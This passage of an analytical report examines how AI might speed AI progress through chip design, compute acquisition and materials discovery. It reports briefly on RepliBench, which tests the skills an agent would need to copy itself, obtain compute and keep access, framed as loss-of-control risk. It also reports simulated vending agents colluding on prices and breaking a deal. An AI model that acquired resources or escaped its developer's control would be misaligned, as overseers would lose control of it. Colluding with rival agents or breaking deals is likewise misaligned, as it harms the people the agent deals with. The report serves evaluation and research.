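| Jalapeño's vector unit | About 13% less standard-cell area | OpenAI's estimate; the circuits work in the finished chip |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10% less standard-cell area | OpenAI's estimate; the circuits work in the finished chip |
| AMD's flagship GPU designs | Up to 14% better PPA | OpenAI's figure; by its account, AMD has adopted some of the changes |
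| Key blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU | Single-digit percentage gains in PPA | AMD verified the gains, by OpenAI's account |

OpenAI says that AMD verified the CPU gains but doesn't say so about the 14 per cent GPU gain. It does say that AMD included some of the GPU changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing and added others to its production files for future versions. Adoption is fairly strong evidence that the changes are correct and useful, since a mistake in a flagship chip would be very expensive, but it doesn't support the exact percentage. OpenAI also doesn't disclose which models it used, as Tom's Hardware notes in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, so outsiders can't tell whether the models that customers use could do the same.

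The figure is hard to interpret because PPA combines three quantities and OpenAI doesn't explain how it turns them into one percentage. A data centre would benefit differently from a block that needs 14 per cent less power than from one that runs 14 per cent faster. "Up to" also means that 14 per cent is the best result, not the average.

OpenAI describes the GPU gains as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. If that is accurate, progress was about 2.4 times as fast as usual. OpenAI doesn't say how it estimated a normal year's progress, how many engineers worked with the model, or how much computing power the search used. Without these figures, readers can't tell how much of the speedup came from the model and how much from putting more effort into the problem.

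### Why gains on blocks are not gains on a whole chip

The gains OpenAI reported for Jalapeño were smaller for larger parts of the chip. Compared with human baselines, it reported improvements of 56 per cent for one type of multiplier and 21 per cent for a block that combines multiplications and additions. The area of the whole matrix unit fell by 10 per cent. The saving on the entire chip must be smaller still, since much of a chip consists of memory, wiring and connections to other chips.

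Suppose, for illustration, that the matrix unit takes up 30 per cent of a chip's area and the vector unit 10 per cent, and that both consist entirely of standard cells. Shrinking the matrix unit by 10 per cent would then save 3 per cent of the chip's area, and shrinking the vector unit by 13 per cent would save 1.3 per cent, or 4.3 per cent in total. If the designers could fill that space with equally useful circuits, the chip would do about 4.5 per cent more work. On the common scale, that equals 15 days of algorithmic progress at threefold yearly growth (r = 3), or 7 days at tenfold growth.

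Even this may be too generous for inference, because when a model generates text one token at a time, the chip often waits for data from memory, and extra arithmetic circuits are of little use while it waits. Saved area can still help in other ways. In Jalapeño, it let the designers fit some circuitry that would otherwise have been too large for its block.

Jalapeño's largest gains probably come from its architecture. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, on three open models, the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Area cuts of about 10 per cent in two units can account for only a small part of that advantage. OpenAI attributes it to designing the chip, memory, network and software together, and has not said that AI invented the architecture.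 Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* notes that the comparison leaves out Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and that the gap narrows when calculated from the power each system draws from the grid.

For AMD's GPU, the most optimistic reading is that every part of the chip improved by 14 per cent and that a developer gets 14 per cent more compute for the same money. In that case g is 1.14, which is worth about 44 days at threefold growth or 21 days at tenfold. (If 14 per cent meant less silicon for the same work, g would be 1/0.86, worth about 50 or 24 days.) For practical purposes this is an upper bound, because 14 per cent was the best result on part of a chip, and a chip is only part of the cost of a data centre.

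The faster pace that OpenAI claims would matter more if it lasted. If AMD's engineers would normally improve the whole chip by 14 per cent a year, and models kept delivering that gain every five months, the chips would improve by 37 per cent a year. The additional growth would noticeably speed up AI progress, adding the equivalent of about 61 days a year at r = 3, or 29 at r = 10. But this assumes that the second and third rounds of rewriting yield as much as the first, and a circuit with a fixed task can't keep shrinking at that rate. New architectures and manufacturing processes would have to supply most of the later gains.

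### OpenAI's test of processor design

The test in the November post involves designing a circuit, unlike the five self-improvement tests in the Astra system card. Its results can show whether newer models are better at circuit design. OpenAI chose two open-source processor cores for the test, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both are small 32-bit cores for embedded devices, and both use RISC-V, an open standard that defines a processor's instructions.

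In the first task, a model gets a core's original hardware description and has to increase its throughput, the number of instructions it completes per second. In the second, it gets written requirements and templates that show how the core connects to the rest of the system, and designs a core of its own. OpenAI scores each design as follows:

1. It checks the core's outputs in simulation. A core that fails scores zero, and so does one that takes up more than 16 times the original area.
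2. It measures instructions per clock cycle on programs that the model hasn't seen, and takes the geometric mean.
3. It multiplies this mean by the highest clock frequency the design could reach, as estimated by Yosys, an open-source synthesis program.
4. It divides the result by the best throughput observed for that core under the same constraints, so the best design scores 1.0.

Suppose a core completes 0.4 instructions per cycle on one program and 0.9 on another. The geometric mean is √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6, so at 100 megahertz the core completes 60 million instructions per second. A redesign raises the mean to 0.8 but lengthens each cycle, so the frequency falls to 90 megahertz. The core now completes 72 million instructions per second, 20 per cent more. If the best design reaches 144 million, the redesign scores 0.5. Because the score depends on both instructions per cycle and frequency,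 a model can't score well by improving one and ruining the other.

In the first task, when each run could use about 112,000 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on average for both cores, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol on both. The evaluation included 9,881 scored runs across both tasks, both cores and all token budgets. If these were divided equally among five models, each model would have about 490 runs for each combination of task and core. By comparison, the Astra system card's test on bugs from real research has 41 items. Random variation is therefore a smaller problem here, but results from two cores are still weak evidence about other kinds of chip.

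At the same token budget, each of the five models did better at designing a new core than at improving the existing one. OpenAI's explanation is that a model starting from requirements can omit features of the original that do little for speed on the test programs, such as performance counters and additional instructions. The company suggests requiring those features, setting a tighter limit on area and checking timing after physical synthesis. The result could also mean that the models are better at original design than at optimisation, which would matter for how much of the work they could take over.

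The area limit is so loose that a design can use 15 times the original area for a small gain in speed without a penalty, although a chip maker could fit 15 copies of the original core in the same space. The test also ignores power, so it covers at most two of the three quantities in PPA, and area only loosely. Because the average counts failed runs as zeros, a model that produces an excellent core half the time can tie with one that always produces a mediocre core. An engineer with a good automatic check would prefer the first model, since the failures are easy to discard.

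OpenAI reports no score for human engineers. The best observed design sets the top of the scale, which avoids the fixed ceiling of PostTrainBench Lite but does not show whether a score of 0.8 would impress an expert. Both cores and many other RISC-V designs have been public for years. The models have probably seen some of this code in training, so the test could partly measure memorization.

Despite these weaknesses, the test is worth copying, and outside evaluators could build a similar one because the cores and Yosys are free. The test can give an early sign that models are getting better at chip design. But a production accelerator is far larger than a microcontroller core, and scores on these cores can't be converted into days of AI progress. OpenAI doesn't connect the scores to any threshold in its safety policy.

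### Redwood and other autonomous designs

OpenAI's models improved parts of chips that people had designed. Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, claims much more autonomy for its system, which designed an inference accelerator called Redwood in August 2026. Two human architects wrote the specification. According to *Redwood* (2026), AI produced everything below it in less than two weeks, including the RTL, the verification environments, formal proofs and the software that runs on the chip. After a change to the specification, a new version was running in under 48 hours.

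Redwood runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and hasn't yet been made as a chip of its own. An FPGA is much slower than a chip made for one design, but it lets a team skip physical design, tape-out and the wait for the factory. These are the slowest and most expensive steps, and the claimed two weeks doesn't include them.

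The comparison with Nvidia depends on a projection. On the FPGA, at 250 megahertz, Redwood generated 12.1 tokens per second with a very small language model, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power processor for robots and similar devices, generated 28, according to iXBT's *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*. Architect Labs calculates that the same design, made in a Samsung process, would reach 49 tokens per second, about four times the measured speed, at about half the Jetson's power. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company calibrated this estimate with measurements from the FPGA. Physical design could lower the projected speed, for example if long wires force a lower clock frequency. Nvidia has also announced a successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027, so a finished Redwood might face a stronger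 competitor.

The evidence for the design's correctness is better. Architect Labs reports that its tests exercised 95 per cent of both the code and the specified functions, and that the first version to move from simulation to the FPGA showed no errors. The untested 5 per cent is a manageable risk on an FPGA, because engineers can fix an error by loading a new configuration, but fixing the same error after tape-out could require a new round of manufacturing.

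Architect Labs also ran a Qwen3 model on Redwood and used it to look for improvements to its own operations. The system found several, and the company calls the experiment an early form of recursive self-improvement. iXBT rightly considers this much narrower than what people usually mean by the term. The experiment completes a loop from chip to model to chip design, but it doesn't show that a faster chip made the model better at finding improvements.

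*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) got further along the design process with a simpler product. Its agent took a RISC-V processor that can run Linux from a concept to a verified layout file, ready for tape-out, in 12 hours without human help. Unlike competitive AI accelerators, general-purpose RISC-V cores are familiar and have many public examples. Together, the two projects suggest that AI can carry out each design step for some chip, but nobody has yet reported an AI accelerator that went through every step without engineers and worked when it came back from the factory.

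### The delay between a design and its use

Scaffolds and scheduling rules are software, so improvements to them can take effect almost at once, but a better circuit can't be used until the chip is made. Jalapeño's dates, most of which OpenAI gave at Hot Chips, show how long that takes even in an unusually fast project.

| Milestone | Date | Months after first RTL |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL | February 2025 | 0 |
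| Tape-out | November 2025 | 9 |
| First chips back from the factory | May 2026 | 15 |
| Planned start of deployment | End of 2026 | About 22 |
| Planned broader rollout | 2027 | 23 or more |

AI mostly shortens the first nine months, before tape-out. Even if models could write and verify the whole design instantly, about 13 months would still pass between tape-out and the first installed chips. In that time, ordinary algorithmic progress would multiply efficiency by about 3.3 if efficiency triples each year, or by 12 if it grows tenfold. AMD's gain is small compared with those 13 months of progress. It equals at most 44 days of progress at the threefold rate or 21 days at the tenfold rate, and developers benefit only after the chips are installed.

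The delay also means that the models that benefit from an improved chip are newer than the one that improved it. OpenAI used o3-mini on Jalapeño in early 2025. By the planned start of deployment, nearly two years later, the company will have replaced that model several times. Feedback through chips is therefore much slower than feedback through scaffolds or training data.

Chip generations can overlap, however. In August, OpenAI's first chip was not yet in its data centres, but the second was deep in development and work on a third had begun. With a new generation every year, improvements could arrive every year after the first, even if each took two years to reach the data centres.

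AI can also shorten some of the work after tape-out. When the first Jalapeño chips arrived, OpenAI's internal models wrote software to test their performance. One attention program went from 0.31 per cent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 per cent in about 40 hours, Infobae reports. The starting figure is so low that the program had clearly not been tuned. Any expert would have achieved most of this nearly 290-fold increase, so the useful result is how quickly it happened. OpenAI also had three open models running at high performance on the chip within two months, although they were not in its original plan. For selected parts of one of these models, AI-generated code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the existing code by human experts.

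Models have less influence on the factory's schedule or the supply of parts. Each Jalapeño needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the three main suppliers have sold their capacity through 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI also has to compete with Nvidia for advanced manufacturing and packaging. A smaller matrix unit lets a factory cut more chips from each wafer, but OpenAI can't use the extra chips without more memory.

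Corrections can add further months. Tom's Hardware reports that a revised version of Jalapeño delivers up to 25 per cent more performance per watt than the first. OpenAI could get that gain only after testing real chips, and it is larger than any of the unit-level savings the company attributes to its models.

Jalapeño only runs trained models, so it can help develop later models only indirectly, by freeing other chips for training or by running the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. AMD's GPUs can also train models, so the same percentage gain on them would help AI development more directly. OpenAI has agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of these GPUs, and AMD expects the first to come online in the second half of 2026. But AMD also sells its chips to other developers, so improvements that OpenAI's models make to the chips will also speed up OpenAI's competitors.

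## Acquiring compute: tests of agents and the spending of companies

A better chip gives a developer more compute for the same money. AI can also bring in more money to spend on compute. A company can sell access to its models and spend the income on data centres, or an agent can obtain money or computing power itself, for example by running a business and using the profit to rent processors from a cloud provider.

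Companies already use sales revenue to buy billions of dollars' worth of compute a year, which doesn't require letting an agent handle money. The evidence on agents that gather resources for themselves comes mostly from simulations and simplified tests.

### RepliBench and the skills for obtaining resources

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests frontier models, introduced RepliBench, a benchmark that measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. A copy needs a computer to run on, and computers cost money, so some of the tasks involve obtaining both. These tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks required for access to financial services.

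The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations over time. The 11 cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute, and keeping access to it. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60 per cent.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models did best at obtaining compute and money, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. An agent that works for its developer would need only to obtain compute and money, because the developer can install the model on a rented machine. The overall score therefore probably understates how well the models could acquire compute for their developers.

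However, the tasks are much easier than real replication. The UK AI Security Institute calls them simplified versions of real actions and considered the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. To replicate in practice, an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps and couldn't retry, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. In a separate summary of the same results, the institute says several of these capabilities are improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments".

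These scores are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better. A success rate is also a poor measure of how much compute an agent could acquire. An agent that can rent one server passes the same task as an agent that could pay for a thousand, but only the second would make much difference to AI development. Tests of how well an agent makes money over time come closer to measuring how much compute it could buy.

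### Running a vending machine for a year

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent has to order products, keep the machine stocked and pay fees. No single step is hard, but the agent has to keep making sensible decisions for a long time.

Early models sometimes failed badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run, but in its shortest it couldn't work out how to stock the products it had ordered, looked for a support team that didn't exist, and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent emails protesting them. This variation between runs would be a serious problem for an owner, since one collapse can wipe out the profit from several good runs.

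Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of a test by the safety-testing company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Suppliers may try to exploit the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. According to Epoch AI, the top models earn only a small fraction of that.

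In a competitive version from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same simulated street in San Francisco. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 came first with an average balance of $11,182. That is about 18 per cent of the human estimate, but the estimate is for a machine without such rivals, and competition pushes prices down. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it.

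The human figure is also only an estimate by the company that built the test. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark from October, has a firmer baseline. Its agents manage a network of machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that follows fixed inventory rules. The program can do nothing else, but an owner who wanted to earn money for compute this way would do better with this cheap program than with most of the agents.

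Real vending machines have also given mixed results. Andon Labs had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms by August 2025. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and people restocked the machines for a fee. In Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, the first phase made no profit because mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the second phase went better. But the project had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional agent roles together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

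Even an excellent score would be tiny compared with what AI developers spend on compute. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. At that rate, $63,000 would pay for about 51 seconds, and covering the whole bill would take some 630,000 machines, each run as well as the estimated human strategy. A very capable agent would presumably pick a better business than vending machines, so these scores are not an upper limit on what agents could earn. The tests measure whether an agent can run a small business steadily, an ability that most large businesses would also require.

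### How Anthropic's sales turn into compute

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and added third-quarter results in November. These figures show more directly than usual how AI sales pay for compute.

The figures in the table should count as unaudited because they all cover only part of a year. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but let a company publish part-year figures without one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated the amounts for research. The fourth column shows revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure.

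| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Of which training, research and internal use | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 | At least $1.20 billion | $2.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.82 | At least $5.93 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 | No estimate | $0.57 billion |

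Before the prospectus, outsiders had to rely on run rates, which project a year's revenue from a short recent period. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The May figure is consistent with second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, which comes to about $46 billion a year. Futurum Group also warns that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than some competitors'. Cloud companies that resell Claude keep a share of the sales. Anthropic reports its revenue before deducting that share and counts the fees it pays its partners as a marketing cost, so it can't spend all of its reported revenue on compute.

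Most of the compute goes into making and improving models. In the first half of 2026, training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent of compute spending, while serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent. Spending on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year. If each dollar had bought the same amount of compute in both years, that increase would be equivalent to about 530 days of algorithmic progress at threefold yearly growth (r = 3), or 250 days at tenfold growth, compared with three to six days for AlphaEvolve's measured savings at Google.

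This doesn't mean AI sped up Anthropic's progress by 530 days. Dollars are only a rough guide to compute, because prices differ between contracts and change over time. The research budget also covers many experiments, so the largest training run may have grown by less than the total. Most importantly, the estimate includes all the money Anthropic spent, whether it came from customers or investors.

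### Money from customers and money from investors

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept about 2 per cent of its revenue, or roughly $23 million, after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. It spent at least $1.2 billion on compute for training and research, so investors paid for nearly all of that compute. A year later, Anthropic kept 66 per cent, or about $10.8 billion, which was more than enough to cover its spending of at least $5.9 billion on such compute. Salaries and other expenses still left the company with an operating loss. Revenue covered about 36 per cent of all operating costs in the first half of 2025 and 96 per cent a year later.

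OpenAI's position was closer to Anthropic's earlier one. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so customers covered about 38 per cent of its costs. These figures come from audited accounts that OpenAI did not file publicly. The journalist Ed Zitron reported the figures and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

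Investors played a larger role than these shares suggest because of when the compute was ordered. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains that Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It must have ordered much of the compute it used in early 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when its revenue was still tiny compared with the coming bill. Customers eventually covered the cost, but Anthropic could sign the contracts only because investors and suppliers expected that they would. A company can therefore acquire compute on the expectation of better AI, before that AI has earned anything.

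The same is true of the next round of spending. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It had therefore used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding, and the rest was available for future bills.

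Anthropic added much more in November, when its IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private share sale raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to over $107 billion, more than six times the company's third-quarter revenue. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Several of them sell Anthropic chips or cloud capacity, so some of their investment will return to them as sales.

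Google and Microsoft are also among the companies that resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The same company can thus be Anthropic's investor, supplier and reseller, which makes it harder to separate the money AI earned from the money its backers put in.

A feedback loop also requires that better models bring in more revenue, and Anthropic's third-quarter results are some evidence that they do. Its revenue grew by 47 per cent, after more than doubling in the previous quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful than their rivals. If that is right, revenue depends heavily on a model's quality relative to its competitors. When one company's model improves, some of its new customers come from other AI companies, so the industry gains less revenue than the company does. Understanding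 AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation. In that case, even a much better model might not pay for the compute that Anthropic has ordered.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, and the company claims that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Neither statement shows how much of Anthropic's revenue resulted from AI's work on AI. To estimate that, an outsider would need to know how much worse the products would have been without that work.

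### Why more money does not quickly become more compute

Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". In May 2026, having outgrown its capacity, it rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI (Fortune, 2026). The deal let Anthropic raise its customers' usage limits.

Renting an existing data centre gives one company more compute without adding any to the world's supply. It can still speed up AI development if the new tenant makes better use of the machines. But if every developer's income doubled overnight, they couldn't all double their compute this way, and would mostly bid up the price of existing machines.

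Anthropic is already paying higher prices for compute. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which it described as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts. If the short-term price is 50 per cent higher, that $5 billion bought only as much compute as $3.3 billion would have under a long contract. Tom's Hardware puts second-quarter revenue at $2.08 per dollar of compute, which implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion for that quarter. The bill therefore rose by nearly 80 per cent in the third quarter, partly because of higher prices, while revenue rose by 47 per cent. The company returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, although a $2 billion charge for matching donations also contributed.

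New supply takes longer. Anthropic's first capacity under its agreement with AMD arrives in 2027, and it expects some of its Google chips only between 2028 and 2031. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory that limits production of Jalapeño also limits production of other AI chips. Finished chips also need a building with enough electricity, and connecting a large site to the grid can take years. Sites are not guaranteed either. Anthropic or the cloud company Lambda can cancel $34.9 billion of their deal if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a facility in time.

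Extra revenue, like a better chip design, would mostly help to train much later models because of the usual wait of 12 to 18 months. An agent that earned a fortune on its own would face the same shortages unless it could outbid existing customers.

Companies can avoid waiting for new compute by moving what they have from customers to research. Anthropic runs its machines as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides them. If it had put all of its compute into training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, the share going to those uses would have grown by about half, worth roughly 137 days at r = 3 or 65 at r = 10. The company would have given up all its revenue from Claude, so it is unlikely to go that far. A partial shift would also need no supplier and could take effect within days. Outsiders would see it only if customers noticed tighter limits or it later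 showed up in the company's accounts.

### Fixed budgets and separate headings

Research task suites such as RE-Bench and MLE-bench fix the compute budget in advance. Otherwise, if one agent had ten times as much compute as another, its higher score might be due only to the extra hardware. The swap test also requires equal budgets.

A test with a fixed compute budget can't measure an agent's ability to acquire more. An agent that could double its compute by legitimate means would get no credit for it, and evaluators would probably disqualify the run. The suites don't measure revenue either, because a model brings it in by being useful to customers. A model could attract enough business to pay for a new data centre without scoring any higher at writing kernels or repairing training code.

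RepliBench tests whether agents can obtain compute, but the UK AI Security Institute discusses the results under loss of control. The institute's overview chart shows self-replication and simplified AI research as separate categories within autonomy, with no combined measure. OpenAI's framework also separates resource acquisition from self-improvement. This division makes sense if the main worry is a system that escapes its developer's control, because such a system needs compute to keep running even if it never trains a successor.

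Gains from better research and from acquiring more compute multiply. If better algorithms get twice as much out of each processor and extra money buys twice as many processors, a developer has four times as much effective compute, equivalent to about 460 days of growth at r = 3 or 220 days at r = 10. Adding a RepliBench score to a research score would not capture this, because a 60 per cent success rate at simplified purchases can't be converted into a quantity of compute. The economic feedback that growth models describe also runs mostly through company sales, which neither RepliBench nor the vending tests measure.

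## Speeding up other sciences: materials discovery and mathematics

Progress in computing depends partly on other sciences. A new insulator could let chip makers build smaller transistors, a better battery could help power a data centre, and a theorem could lead to an algorithm that needs fewer operations. AI that speeds up chemistry, physics or mathematics could therefore improve later AI systems even if nobody uses it for AI research.

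Improving AI through materials discovery or mathematics takes four steps. Someone makes a discovery, engineers turn it into a device or method, companies adopt it in chips, power supplies or algorithms, and developers use the result to train more capable models.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Proposing materials, finding proofs | Making and identifying a sample, checking a proof |
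| Device or method | Simulating a device, writing code for an algorithm | Testing prototypes, trying the algorithm on large models |
| Adoption | Planning production, tuning software | Adapting factories, testing reliability, making and installing chips |
| More capable models | Designing and debugging training runs | The training runs themselves |

Suppose discovering a material takes two years and the remaining steps take three, four and one. AI that makes discovery ten times as fast would shorten the whole process from 10 years to 8.2. Chipmakers can be especially slow to adopt new materials. The industry was studying hafnium-based insulators in the 1990s, and Intel first sold processors containing one in 2007.

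### GNoME's predicted crystals

GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, is the best-known attempt to speed up materials discovery. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues used it to look for stable crystals in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other compounds made from the same elements has lower energy.

GNoME creates candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, or by choosing a formula and trying 100 random arrangements of its atoms. A neural network predicts which candidates have low enough energy. Density functional theory (DFT), a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics, then checks the best ones, and the results become training data for the next round. The share of selected structures that passed this check rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent in six rounds.

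The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. When Merchant and colleagues also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 were still stable. Before that, 48,000 computationally stable crystals were known. The new structures include hundreds of possible lithium conductors for batteries and tens of thousands of layered materials, which are of interest for electronics.

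Experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. These matches are good evidence that GNoME can find real crystals, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of compounds in the database that were new, credible and useful at once. About 11 per cent of the entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which makes most of those entries impractical. Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a known compound with a closely related structure for each.

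Their most important objection concerns disorder. GNoME lists a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen in which the two metals occupy separate positions in the crystal. Terbium and samarium atoms have the same charge and nearly the same size in this compound, so in a real sample they would almost certainly mix at random. The result would probably be a variant of a known type of compound.

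The calculations miss this because they describe matter at absolute zero. Random mixing of two equally common elements lowers the free energy by about kT ln 2 for each position they share, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This effect is zero at absolute zero, but at 1,000 °C it is about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per shared position. Two of the five atoms in the terbium compound's formula occupy such positions, so the effect averages 30 meV per atom, nearly three times GNoME's typical prediction error of 11 meV.

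DeepMind said it stands by "all claims" in the paper, Silicon Republic reports. Merchant and colleagues had also repeated some of their calculations with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84 per cent of the new crystals with two or three elements remained stable. This answers doubts about the accuracy of the energies but not the objection about disorder, because the more accurate calculations still give every atom a fixed place.

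### The A-Lab and the dispute over its results

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab to make predicted compounds without human help. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it works:

1. Models trained on published recipes propose up to five ways to make a target compound, with a temperature for each.
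2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, then load them into a furnace, which keeps them at that temperature for four hours.
3. After the sample cools, robots grind it and measure how it scatters X-rays. Other models use the pattern to work out which compounds are present.
4. If the target makes up half of the sample or less, the lab tries a new recipe that avoids the reactions that held back the earlier ones.

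The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, and 30 per cent of them produced their target. The original paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the compounds was new and that two thirds were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. They also found serious errors in the automated Rietveld refinement, which fits a calculated X-ray pattern to the measured one. An automated search described in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* later took only seconds to find a close match among known crystals for every disputed compound.

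Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 that further data confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say the compounds were new to the prediction platform but "not necessarily new to science". Their manual reanalysis, which other scientists reviewed, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 36 successes from 57 targets.

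The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as success. The A-Lab team counts making a partly disordered version of the target material as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues regard that version as a different material, often one already known. By either standard, the robots did weeks of laboratory work without people. The analysis was the weak point, and in a laboratory that plans its next experiments from its own results, a wrong identification can also lead to poorly chosen experiments later.

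### Autonomous laboratories in 2026

More recent tests show that the predictions can be unreliable. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, then heated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week. Only three compounds were new and had an ordered structure that a database had predicted. Ten of the targets formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones.

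Success seems to depend heavily on the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as expected, all from a family that chemists understand well. In another study, none of 15 did. Better software could filter out some bad candidates. All three new compounds in the Florida experiment had a predicted chance of disorder of at most 20 per cent, but several others with even lower values failed to form.

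Automation has not yet removed the backlog. Automated synthesis has "not considerably changed" the overall rate at which researchers discover and make materials, according to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026). *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) reports that autonomous laboratories have succeeded at tasks such as improving thin films, but are hard to scale up for work that needs high temperatures or several processing steps. There is also little experimental data to learn from, a limit that Smit and Garcia (2026) discuss alongside the complexity of synthesis in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*.

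At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. A hundred laboratories would need about three years, and researchers could start with the most promising candidates. Extra furnaces let a laboratory try more compounds at once, but each compound still needs time to react. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets the A-Lab failed to make. When people reground some of the samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

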